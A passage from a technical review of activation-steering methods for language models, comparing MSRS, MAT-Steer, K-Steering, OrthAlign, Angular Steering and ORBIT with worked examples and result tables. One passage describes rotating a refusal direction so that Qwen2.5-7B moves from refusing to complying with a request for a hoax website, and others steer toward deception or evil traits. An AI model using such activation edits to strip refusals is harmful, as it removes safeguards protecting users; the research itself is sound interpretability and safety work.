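| ReFT, one space for all | 49.5 | 63.7 | 30 | 45.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 49.7 | 62.2 | 14 | 42.0 |
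| MSRS | 56.3 | 64.5 | 36 | 52.9 |

The benefit is clearest for refusal. Training both attributes in one space made the model refuse less often than it did without steering, while MSRS made it refuse more often and follow instructions better. On BBQ, MSRS gains less than a point over a single space. MSRS also adds the weighting network and the SVD directions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the attributes.

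The true gain on TruthfulQA may be smaller than reported, because Jiang and colleagues give 56.3 here but between 52.5 and 52.8 for the two versions of MSRS that they compare elsewhere. Their results on general knowledge also probably contain a copying error, because the subject scores for steered Llama are almost identical to those for steered Qwen.

A more focused experiment kept the total number of directions fixed and varied how many were shared. Performance was best when 20% to 40% were shared, and worse when all or none were. This is some evidence that complete separation hurts performance, and it agrees with the earlier finding that removing all overlap between personality traits weakened steering.

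MAT-Steer did much worse in these tests than in its own paper. It raised TruthfulQA by 4 points instead of 12 and BBQ by 1.4 instead of 8.6, and it lowered refusal by 7. The model and the pairs of attributes were different, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so the true figure for a new application may lie anywhere in between. (The next section covers how ORBIT compares with these trained methods.)

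### More attributes, smaller gains

Jiang and colleagues also trained up to ten attributes together, adding safety, maths and writing style, among others. For each attribute, they averaged over five random choices of companions. TruthfulQA here is the average of two scores, so it differs from the table above:

| Attributes | Directions in total | TruthfulQA | BBQ | Instruction-following | Refusal |
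|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36.6 | 60.8 | 12 | 49.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 43.5 | 64.8 | 35 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 36 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 17 | 38.7 | 62.5 | 26 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 24 | 36.9 | 59.2 | 8 | 50.3 |

Steering two attributes together worked about as well as steering one alone. With ten, almost all of the improvement disappeared, and bias and instruction-following were worse than with no steering. The 24 perpendicular directions fit easily into 4,096 dimensions, so lack of room can't be the reason. Jiang and colleagues blame the shared directions, because they think dominant attributes such as refusal take them over. Another possible cause is that the number of directions per attribute fell from 4 to 2.4.

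Nguyen and colleagues report the opposite trend for MAT-Steer, whose lead over other methods on HelpSteer grew as the number of attributes increased from one to four. But MAT-Steer's own quality could have fallen over that range if the other methods got worse faster.

In the MSRS experiments, Jiang and colleagues also trained a subspace for helpfulness on data mixed with examples for coherence. The subspace still matched helpfulness better than coherence when 55% of the examples were for coherence, but steering became much weaker at about 61%. This suggests that moderate unintended overlap in the training examples is tolerable, at least for two attributes that don't conflict.

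### Following a classifier instead of fixed directions

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, do without steering vectors. Their method, K-Steering, trains a small neural network to recognise from an activation which of K attributes a reply has. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and gives a score for each attribute. To steer, they compute

L(h) = −(average score of the wanted attributes) + (average score of the unwanted ones)

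and move the activation in the direction that lowers L fastest:

h′ = h − α∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L(h) lists how quickly L rises with each entry of h. Suppose that at the activation (3, 4), the score for "empathetic" rises at rates of (0.5, 0.2) along the two axes and the score for "concise" rises at rates of (−0.1, 0.4). Steering toward both moves the activation along the average, (0.2, 0.3), so with α = 2 it ends at (3.4, 4.6). The rates, and therefore the shift, would be different at another activation.

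K-Steering stores no fixed directions, so it has none to make orthogonal. A single step still averages one push per attribute, as in CAA, so opposed pushes partly cancel. Unlike in CAA, the pushes depend on the activation, and they come from a classifier trained to tell the attributes apart, which discourages it from relying on what they share. If the classifier's scores were a linear function of the activation, the pushes would be the same everywhere and K-Steering would reduce to adding fixed vectors. Taking several small steps lets the direction change as the activation moves.

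The researchers tested six conversational tones and ten debating styles, such as arguing by analogy or from data. For each method, they searched for the largest strength at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the text coherent. A separate classifier on the model's last layer then measured how much steering raised the average probability of the wanted attributes:

| Wanted attributes | Method | Tones, OLMo | Tones, Llama | Tones, Mistral | Debate, OLMo | Debate, Llama |
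|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | CAA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | CAA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering does better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception is two tones on Mistral, although Oozeer and colleagues claim in their text that it beats CAA throughout.

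The fall from one attribute to three exaggerates how much worse the steering gets, because the largest possible increase is also smaller. If the probabilities of the six tones add up to 1, they average 1/6 without steering, and three target tones can average at most 1/3. The largest possible increase is therefore 0.17 for three tones and 0.83 for one. On OLMo, K-Steering achieved 44% of the possible increase with one tone and 54% with three.

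A more serious problem is that a classifier's score may rise without much change in the text. K-Steering descends from a method for attacking models through their activations, and changing an activation to raise a classifier's score can exploit the classifier's errors. In an earlier post on the project, Luke measured success at the layer being steered. Average probabilities for two wanted tones were often 0.96 or more with K-Steering and around 0.3 with CAA. (Averages as high as 0.96 are possible only if the classifier's probabilities didn't have to add up to 1.) K-Steering's advantage is far smaller in the later paper, which measures at the last layer. Luke had warned that a classifier at the steered layer might be less reliable. The post also reports that with three tones, one sometimes almost vanished, usually with CAA but occasionally with K-Steering.

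Oozeer and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to judge how strongly the replies showed the wanted attributes. They tested the 15 combinations where the classifier measured the biggest difference between the methods. K-Steering won 10 of the 15 comparisons, but it would win at least that many about 15% of the time if the winners were chosen at random. With three attributes, CAA won 3 of the 5 comparisons.

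When the researchers steered at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, toward one debating style and away from another, each method did better on two of the six pairs, and they were equal on the other two. Taking up to ten steps helped when the steps were small, but large steps quickly made the text incoherent.

On 171 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, K-Steering left Llama's score at 57.3% for one, two and three tones, while CAA lowered it to between 52.8% and 55.5%. This favours K-Steering, but the unchanged score could also mean that steering barely affected the answers to this kind of question.

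### The same idea in the model's weights

Fine-tuning runs into the same conflicts, and researchers have applied orthogonality there as well. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, train a model on one preference after another, for instance safety and then helpfulness. After the safety training, they use SVD to find the directions in which it hardly changed the weights. Helpfulness training may then change the weights only along those directions:

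ΔW = P∇L, with P = ÛÛᵀ

The columns of Û are the permitted directions, and P projects the helpfulness update onto them. A direction that hardly mattered for safety can start to matter once training makes it stronger. The researchers therefore simulate such an increase and permit as many directions as they can without changing a safety score by more than a set tolerance.

Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.96% over the best competing methods for three preferences, and 20.23% for two. Their mathematical argument that earlier preferences are preserved assumes that a small change outside the protected directions has no first-order effect on safety. This assumption may fail as changes grow.

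### The cost of a fixed list

Training for all the attributes together makes it harder to change the list later. In MAT-Steer, the matching loss and the orthogonality penalty make each vector depend on all the others, so adding warmth to a model steered for truthfulness and low bias means retraining the two existing vectors along with the new one. MSRS has the same limitation, because its shared directions depend on every attribute and its separate directions depend on the attributes that came earlier.

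Retraining doesn't take much compute. For three attributes on an 8-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to find the directions and 28 minutes to train the edit, on one older graphics card. Nguyen and colleagues reached 60.05 on TruthfulQA with a tenth of their training data. When they added a fourth task, school science questions, the scores on the first three fell by 0.32 points on average, compared with 2.74 for fine-tuning. It may take more work to collect good and bad examples for the new attribute and to repeat all the tests, since any of the old behaviours could have changed.

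K-Steering is more flexible because one classifier covers every combination of its K attributes, including combinations that steer away from some of them, although Oozeer and colleagues calibrated the strength separately for each combination. Adding a new attribute still requires training a new classifier. Sequential methods, such as OrthAlign and the personality sliders of Hoppe and colleagues, can add an attribute at the end without redoing the earlier ones, but removing or revising an early attribute would undermine those added after it.

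## Rotating activations within a shared subspace

ORBIT needs no training, so adding or removing an attribute takes only a short calculation. Its rotation within a shared subspace extends Angular Steering, a method for a single attribute.

### One attribute, one plane

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) treat steering as a rotation in a plane defined by two perpendicular unit vectors. The first, b₁, is the direction of the attribute being steered. For refusal, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 416 harmful and 512 harmless requests at two points in every layer, and chose the difference that was most similar to the others. For the second, b₂, they found the direction along which these differences varied most and removed its projection on b₁.

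To steer, they split the activation h into the part that lies in the plane, h_P, and the rest. They then point the first part at a chosen angle θ from b₁:

h′ = (h − h_P) + ‖h_P‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Suppose h = (3, 4, 12) and the plane is that of the first two coordinates. The part of h in the plane is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Rotating that part to 0° changes h to (5, 0, 12), and rotating it to 90° changes h to (0, 5, 12). The third coordinate stays at 12, and the total length stays at 13.

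The behaviour changes gradually with the angle. In one example, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B for a hoax website that would cause panic. The model refused at 20°, described what such a site might look like at 100°, complied at 200°, and instead offered a site about spotting misinformation at 300°. An adaptive version rotates only the activations with a positive projection on b₁. This helped most in the two models with 3 billion parameters, which often wrote incoherent text when every activation was rotated.

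Vector addition and directional ablation are also rotations if we rescale the result to the original length. Adding (3, 0, 0) to the activation (3, 4, 12) gives (6, 4, 12), which reduces the angle between the activation and the steering direction from 77° to 65°. Ablation gives (0, 4, 12), at exactly 90°. These rotations happen in the plane containing the activation and the steering direction, which varies with the activation, whereas Angular Steering uses a fixed plane.

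Vu and Nguyen also compared addition with rotation in the activation's own plane, after tuning both. According to one of their two classifiers, the two methods produced exactly the same share of harmful replies in each of the six models. Rotation was easier to tune because an angle, unlike the strength of an added vector, has a limited range.

### Why the plane matters

The choice of plane largely determined whether the model kept its general abilities. Vu and Nguyen tested both planes on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with 100 questions each. Scores held up at most angles in the fixed plane but fell sharply in the activation's own plane, except near 90°.

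In the example above, rotating (3, 4, 12) to 0° in its own plane gives (13, 0, 0), which keeps only the original's length. Rotating it to 90° gives about (0, 4.1, 12.3), which keeps the proportions of everything perpendicular to the steering direction. Rotation in a fixed plane changes only two of the activation's thousands of dimensions, so the same angle makes a much smaller edit.

However, rotating within the fixed plane lowered Qwen2.5-3B's benchmark scores at angles between 160° and 280°, which Vu and Nguyen attribute to other features that share the plane. The plane also has to contain the right direction, since rotating within planes built from two random directions had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

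### ORBIT step by step

To steer several attributes at once, one could rotate the activation in each attribute's plane and combine the results. Ghasemi and colleagues tried six ways of doing this for empathy and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, such as adding up the changes or applying the rotations in turn. All six left sycophancy at about 2 out of 10, its level without steering. ORBIT raised sycophancy from 1.9 to 3.4 and empathy from 6.8 to 8.8.

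ORBIT uses a single rotation for all K attributes. Like Angular Steering, it edits the normalized vectors that attention and the MLP receive in every layer. It works as follows:

1. Find two axes for each attribute. The first, uₖ, is the CAA vector rescaled to length 1. The second is the direction along which the differences between positive and negative examples vary most, after removing its projection on uₖ.
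2. Apply SVD to all 2K axes. This gives perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same subspace, and they become the columns of a matrix E.
3. Compute a gate for each attribute from the activation's projection on its first axis: sₖ = h·uₖ and gₖ = max(0, −sₖ). The gate stays closed if the projection is positive.
4. Combine the attributes with open gates into one target direction: r = g₁u₁ + … + g_K u_K and t = r/‖r‖. If every gate is closed, leave the activation alone.
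5. Split the activation into h_in = EEᵀh, the part inside the subspace, and h⊥ = h − h_in. Then point the first part at the target without changing its length: h_in′ = ‖h_in‖t.
6. Put the two parts back together: h′ = h_in′ + h⊥.

To lower an attribute instead of raising it, reverse the sign of its first axis.

Suppose two attributes have first axes u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the shared subspace is the first two coordinates. (With two attributes it would normally have four dimensions.) For h = (−3, 0, 4), the projections are −3 and −1.8, so the gates are 3 and 1.8. Then r = 3u₁ + 1.8u₂ = (4.08, 1.44, 0), and t is about (0.94, 0.33, 0). The part of h inside the subspace has length 3, so rotating it to point along t gives (2.83, 1.00, 4). The projections are now 2.83 and 2.50, and the activation still has length 5.

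After the rotation, ORBIT can add a boost:

α(g₁δ₁ + … + g_K δ_K)

Here δₖ is the mean difference between the positive and negative examples, projected onto the attribute's plane. The projection leaves this difference unchanged, because it defines the plane's first axis. The boost therefore adds the original CAA vectors, each multiplied by its gate. In the example, if both CAA vectors have length 1 and α is 0.1, the boost moves the activation to (3.24, 1.14, 4) and increases its length to 5.27.

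### What ORBIT preserves

ORBIT preserves the part of each vector perpendicular to its subspace, but only at the point where it intervenes. It edits vectors after normalization, so no rescaling step shrinks the perpendicular part before it reaches attention or the MLP. Those components then process the whole edited vector, and their outputs can change in any direction.

The rotation can erase an attribute that the activation already expresses well. Suppose warmth and conciseness lie along the first two coordinates and the activation is (−0.01, 4, 12). Only the warmth gate opens, so the target is pure warmth and the result is (4, 0, 12), with no conciseness left. Ghasemi and colleagues mention that the subspace may shrink to a single attribute's plane, which could prevent this, but their pseudocode always uses the joint subspace.

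The same example shows that the rotation switches on abruptly. At (0.01, 4, 12), both gates are closed and nothing happens, but lowering the warmth to −0.01 causes a complete realignment. This is because r is divided by its length, so the gates set only the balance between attributes. Ghasemi and colleagues describe the correction as proportional to how strongly a token opposes the attribute, which is true of the boost but not of the rotation.

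ORBIT also treats a projection of zero as neutral, which may be wrong. If cold replies average 2 along the warmth direction and warm ones average 6, the gate stays closed for a typical cold reply. If the averages are −6 and −2, it opens even for a typical warm one. Vu and Nguyen found that harmful and harmless requests fall on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction, but this may not hold for tones such as conciseness. A threshold halfway between the two averages would be more natural, though the rotation would still turn activations around the origin.

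### How much comes from the boost

The versions with a calibrated boost achieved the best scores for one and two attributes, so ORBIT's best results don't come from a method that preserves length. A test on pairs of personality traits in Qwen-2.5-7B separates the two contributions. The scores are out of 10 for the traits and out of 100 for coherence:

| Steering | Trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
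| CAA at strength 0 | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| Rotation only | 2.43 | 86.2 |
| Rotation and standard boost | 3.51 | 82.2 |
| Rotation and double boost | 4.12 | 56.6 |

CAA at strength 0 should be the same as no steering. Measured from that baseline, rotation accounts for only 0.30 of the 1.38 points gained with the standard boost, or about a fifth. The main results list a lower unsteered score of 1.66 for the same model and traits, which would raise rotation's share to about two fifths. Either way, most of the improvement comes from adding gated CAA vectors.

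This also complicates the comparison with separate rotations. Ghasemi and colleagues use that comparison to argue that ORBIT works because of the joint subspace. If their ORBIT run included the boost and the separate rotations didn't, some of the difference would come from the boost. The difference was small anyway for the concise and expert tones, where ORBIT averaged 7.03 and the best combination of separate rotations averaged 6.91.

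### Scoring balance between attributes

If steering changes one attribute by +4 and another by −0.1, the average change is +1.95, which looks like success. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore use a score they call geometric gain. Apart from a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, its size is the geometric mean of the absolute changes:

(|Δ₁| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

The score is positive only if every attribute improves. In the example, the size is √(4 × 0.1) = 0.63, so the score is −0.63.

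Geometric gain helps detect imbalance, but its negative values are hard to interpret. For example, changes of +1 and −0.1 score −0.32, while a larger improvement in the first attribute with the same drop in the second scores worse, at −0.63.

The reported gains also don't quite fit the definition. With one attribute, the gain should equal the change in the score. For single traits in Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT raised the average score from 1.43 to 3.99, a change of 2.56, but the reported gain is 4.36. The ordinary scores are therefore safer for comparing methods.

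### Results for one, two and three attributes

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on two benchmarks. ToneBank, which Oozeer and colleagues created for K-Steering, has questions that a model can answer in different tones, and the tests used five tones. TraitFactory is new and covers 13 personality traits. The main tests used deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the target attributes.

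The scores below are averages over Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the lowest and highest geometric gain among the three models:

| Benchmark | Attributes | No steering | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT | ORBIT's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank | 1 | 3.92 | 6.14 | 4.28 | 6.43 | 2.76 to 3.30 |
| ToneBank | 2 | 5.04 | 5.80 | 4.95 | 6.16 | 0.81 to 1.42 |
| ToneBank | 3 | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.03 | 5.68 | 0.02 to 0.59 |
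| TraitFactory | 1 | 1.37 | 2.59 | 1.72 | 3.46 | 2.52 to 4.36 |
| TraitFactory | 2 | 1.70 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 3.61 | 1.29 to 2.32 |
| TraitFactory | 3 | 1.86 | 2.13 | 1.86 | 3.59 | 0.61 to 1.22 |

With two or three personality traits, ORBIT scored almost 2 points higher than the unsteered model, while CAA and K-Steering barely improved on it. ORBIT's coherence scores were usually a few points below those of the unsteered model. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescored the TraitFactory results for Qwen, ORBIT also came first for two and three traits, but not for one.

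For tones, the advantage shrinks as the number of attributes grows. With three tones, CAA scored slightly higher than ORBIT on two of the three models. The +0.02 gain comes from Llama-3.2-3B. Ghasemi and colleagues argue that positive gains in every setting confirm that all attributes improve together, but their other measures contradict this. With three tones on Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest tone fell by 0.99 points on average, and only 48% of the targeted tones improved.

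Scores for different numbers of attributes aren't directly comparable. Each tone appears equally often among the singles, pairs and triples, so the unsteered average should stay about the same. Instead, it rises from 3.92 to 5.20, perhaps because the judge scores differently when it rates several tones at once. A fair comparison uses the unsteered score in the same row. For four and five tones, ORBIT scored 5.16 and 4.90 in Llama-3.1-8B, ahead of CAA at 4.64 and 4.58, but without unsteered scores we can't tell whether any method helped.

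A therapy assistant needs more empathy and less sycophancy. Ghasemi and colleagues tested raising one attribute while lowering another only for tones, by making Llama-3.2-3B more casual and less expert. The casual score rose from 1.5 to 8.2 and the expert score fell from 7.3 to 1.4, while coherence fell from 95 to 84. Doing the same with empathy and sycophancy would be harder because they tend to go together, whereas casual speech and formal expertise are already near opposites.

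### Why K-Steering does worse here than in its own paper

K-Steering scored below CAA in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and number of attributes, and tied in the other. In its own paper, K-Steering beat CAA in 14 of 15 comparisons. The choice of model can't fully explain this difference, because both papers test Llama-3.2-3B on ToneBank and still reach opposite conclusions.

One likely reason is tuning. Oozeer and colleagues trained a classifier with 256 units per hidden layer for 30 passes through the data, and searched for a steering strength between 0.1 and 1,024. Ghasemi and colleagues used 128 units and 5 passes, and searched between 1 and 32.

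The narrower search may explain the results on Qwen, where K-Steering barely changed the scores or the coherence. The search picks the largest strength that keeps the text coherent, so it probably reached its upper limit before the steering had much effect. The narrower search can't explain the results on the Llama models, where K-Steering lowered coherence by several points in most tests without raising the scores much. Those results suggest a poor steering direction and possibly an undertrained classifier.

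CAA may also have been a stronger baseline in the ORBIT tests. Ghasemi and colleagues built each vector by contrasting a tone with its explicit opposite, such as extremely brief replies with extremely verbose ones. Oozeer and colleagues contrasted each tone with the other tones in the dataset, which may give a less distinct direction.

The two papers also measured success differently. Oozeer and colleagues mainly used their last-layer classifier, which had the same design as the classifier used for steering and showed a much larger advantage for K-Steering than their text judge did. Ghasemi and colleagues used only text judges, which measure something closer to what a user would notice. Separating the effects of tuning and judging would require scoring the same replies with both measures.

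### Comparison with MAT-Steer and MSRS

Ghasemi and colleagues also compared ORBIT with MAT-Steer on personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B. For pairs of traits, the score was 1.42 without steering, 1.51 with MAT-Steer and 3.08 with ORBIT.

A second comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 500 prompts from HelpSteer. The aim was to make replies more helpful, more coherent and less wordy. GPT-4o rated each quality from 0 to 4:

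| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT, no boost | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

Both trained methods produced worse replies than no steering did. ORBIT made replies somewhat shorter and slightly more coherent, with no real change in helpfulness.

The methods learned from different kinds of data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between rotation and training. ORBIT's directions came from prompts that contrasted the desired qualities with their opposites. MAT-Steer learned from existing replies that people had rated, which differ in many ways besides the desired qualities. Ghasemi and colleagues also had to reverse MAT-Steer's original goal of greater verbosity.

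Although ORBIT avoids retraining, it still needs examples for each new attribute, and the strength of the boost needs calibrating for each combination.

### Does preserving length help?

Angular Steering and ORBIT's rotation both preserve an activation's length, on the reasoning that its direction represents the attribute and a normal length keeps the text fluent. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested these two ideas separately in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, steering seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for truthfulness, sentiment and low toxicity.

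Their results support the first idea. They trained linear probes to detect each attribute from the full activation, from its length alone, and from the activation rescaled to length 1. Probes on the full and rescaled activations were about equally accurate, while probes on length alone did little better than chance.

The second idea did worse when Aparin and Gaintseva tested it. They rotated every activation at one layer until it had a chosen cosine γ with the steering direction, then multiplied its length by β. At γ = 0.7, increasing β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8, while the steering scores changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Perplexity at this γ was always lowest with β = 1.2, the largest value they tried, so the best value could be higher.

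Rotating an activation toward a steering direction without changing its length shrinks the component perpendicular to that direction. Suppose we want to raise the cosine of (3, 4) with (1, 0) from 0.6 to 0.8. Rotation gives (4, 3), which reduces the perpendicular component from 4 to 3. Addition gives (5.33, 4), which points in the same direction but leaves the perpendicular component at 4 and increases the length from 5 to 6.67. When Aparin and Gaintseva compared the two methods at high values of γ, addition had lower perplexity and preserved more of the model's general knowledge.

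Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity, so it can represent the steered attribute without displacing other information. But normalization gives the next layer the same input for (4, 3) and (5.33, 4), so the added length gives that layer no extra information. As with MAT-Steer's rescaling, the length matters only further on, where it may help by diluting what later layers add to the residual stream in response to an unusual input.

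These results don't transfer directly to ORBIT. Aparin and Gaintseva edited the residual stream at one layer, in each activation's own plane. At γ = 0.7, the component along the steering direction alone makes up 49% of the activation's squared length. ORBIT edits normalized vectors in every layer and changes only the part inside its subspace, which may be a much smaller share of the vector's squared length.

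Still, the study weakens the case for preserving length as a general rule and suggests that the extra length from ORBIT's boost isn't necessarily harmful. A direct test would compare ORBIT with the boost to the same method with each edited vector rescaled to its original length.

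## Setting the strength and checking what the model still knows

Almost every steering method has a strength to choose, whether it is a multiplier, a target value or the size of a boost. A higher strength usually changes behaviour more, but it also does more damage to the model's other abilities. The claim that steering doesn't erase a model's knowledge can mean three different things:

1. **The weights are unchanged.** The model goes back to normal when someone turns the steering off, although any text it wrote while steered stays in the conversation and can influence later replies.
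2. **The information is still in the activation.** Some calculation could recover it from the steered activation.
3. **The model can still use the information.** It still solves the problems that it could solve before.

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, but the model can still fail to use what it knows, including information in the prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives an example in which a maths problem stated the price of a pizza, but a model steered toward seeking power replied that "the cost of the pizza is not provided".

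### Which edits can be undone

Adding a fixed vector loses no information at the steered layer, because subtracting the same vector recovers the original activation. Rescaling the result to the activation's original length also loses no information, as long as the added vector is shorter than the original activation.

Directional ablation can't be undone, and neither can setting an attribute to a chosen value, because different activations end up the same. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, propose two milder edits that change an activation only if its projection on the steering direction falls below a threshold. One moves the projection to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the threshold, so a projection 2 units below ends up 2 units above. The table applies each edit to three activations,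 with a steering direction of (1, 0), a target of 5 and a threshold of 3:

| Edit | (1, 4) | (2, 4) | (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (3, 0) | (4, 4) | (5, 4) | (8, 4) |
| Ablate | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Set to target | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Set to target if below threshold | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Reflect if below threshold | (5, 4) | (4, 4) | (5, 4) |

Only addition keeps all three activations distinct. Reflection preserves the difference between the two activations that it moves, but an activation that ends at (5, 4) could have started at (1, 4) or (5, 4).

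ORBIT's rotation also loses information. With one attribute, it rotates every activation whose gate is open to the same direction within the attribute's plane. For example, (−3, 4, 12) and (−4, 3, 12) both become (5, 0, 12). With K attributes and all gates open, the part of the activation inside the subspace normally has 2K independent numbers before the rotation and K afterwards. But ORBIT edits only the normalized copy that attention or the MLP receives. The residual stream keeps the original, so a later component with a different subspace may still receive the lost information.

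Losing one number out of 4,096 may not matter much, because the same information may also lie along other directions, or attention may retrieve it from unsteered tokens. The loss is more serious if the steering direction encodes something besides the intended attribute. For instance, if a warmth direction also reflects how distressed a patient sounds, setting every token to the same value along that direction would remove some of the information about distress.

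A reversible edit can still ruin the model's performance. In Deng's experiment, the model could solve hardly any maths problems with the plain sum, even though the plain sum uses only additions.

Linear probes can test whether information is still in an activation, but for a fixed addition we already know the result at the steered layer. A probe with weights w and offset b gives

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + αw·v

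The last term is the same for every activation, so shifting the probe's threshold by that amount restores its original accuracy exactly. A more informative test would train probes on later layers, with and without steering. The benchmarks below instead test whether the model can use its knowledge, which is what matters to someone relying on its answers.

### Choosing a strength under a budget

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) sets out a procedure for CAA that limits how much ability the model may lose. Each stage uses a separate set of questions. For sycophancy, the procedure uses 900 questions to build the vector, 300 to choose the settings and 300 for the final test.

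1. **Build the vectors.** Extract a vector for each behaviour at every layer, and rescale the vectors within a layer to a common length.
2. **Choose the layer by its effect on behaviour.** Steer at every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1, and find the layer where the two results differ most. Then try nine multipliers from −2 to 2 at each layer in a nine-layer window around it. Keep the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.
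3. **Choose the strength under a capability budget.** At that layer, measure how each multiplier changes accuracy on three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). Take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each change. Reject the multiplier if any of the three shows a loss larger than the budget. From the remaining multipliers, which always include 0, pick the one with the largest effect on behaviour.
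4. **Freeze the settings and test them on new questions.** The settings survive if the confidence interval for the behavioural effect lies above zero and all three capability tests still meet the budget. If they fail, don't pick new settings using the same test questions, because those questions would then become tuning data.

Suppose that multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 change the behaviour by 6, 11 and 15 points, and that the worst lower bounds for capability are −0.8, −2.4 and −6.1 points. The largest of these multipliers that stays within a budget of 1 point is 0.5. With a budget of 3 or 5 points, it is 1.

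Raj tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour up and down gives 56 combinations per budget:

| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Survived | Share of those steered | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

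Across all nonzero settings, steering raised the average probability of the intended answer by 12.5 points on the questions used for tuning and 12.4 points on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but 15 failed the capability tests.

Some of those failures are probably due to chance. Suppose steering changes the correctness of 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, with as many gains as losses. True accuracy is then unchanged, but the standard error of the measured change is √(0.05/1500), or about 0.6 points, so the confidence interval extends about 1.1 points below zero. A setting that does no harm would therefore usually fail a 1-point budget, so a budget that small needs a much larger test. Settings that pass the first time may also have been lucky, and may do worse on new questions.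 Raj also says that the low survival rate may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds.

Counting from 0, the best layer was between 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28. To make strengths comparable between layers and models, Raj also reports the length of the push divided by the average length of the activations at that layer.

Choosing the layer before measuring capability keeps the search small, but it may miss a layer where steering works slightly less well and harms capability much less.

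Raj steered one behaviour at a time. To apply the procedure to several attributes, one could first fix the proportions of the vectors, for example by solving for the strengths jointly as described earlier, and then choose a single multiplier for the whole sum that stays within the budget. Each attribute still needs its own test on new questions. The budget may also require a lower strength than the calibrated range of Ogasawara and colleagues allows, since they chose that range by its effect on behaviour.

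### Losses that the budget misses

Steering within the budget can still damage abilities that the three tests don't measure. When Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. The test had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 settings showed a loss clearly different from zero, so the average is more reliable than any single result. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and generally rose more when the push was longer relative to the activations.

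One likely reason for the larger loss on GSM8K is that the model has to write out a solution while steering acts on every token, so errors can build up. The three protected tests only compare fixed answers. Protected tests for a therapy assistant should therefore resemble its work, such as explaining a drug interaction in full sentences or remembering an allergy the patient mentioned earlier.

Behavioural effects can also differ in written replies. GPT-5.6 Sol rated replies to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, without knowing which replies came from a steered model:

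| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but steering hallucination in either direction increased hallucination. Someone who checked only the multiple-choice results might use a vector meant to reduce hallucination that instead increases it. Raj didn't check the ratings against human judgements. With two of the steered settings, Llama 3.1 also sometimes produced replies that hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens.

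Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found a similar problem in summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered 13 models for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. With multipliers above 2, the models invented facts that fitted the steering, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Steering for sentiment led to more invented facts than steering for readability. Larger models' summaries stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that made smaller models' summaries much worse.

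Invented facts are easy to miss because they can appear while the text is still fluent. A coherence score may not detect them, so someone has to compare the reply with its source.

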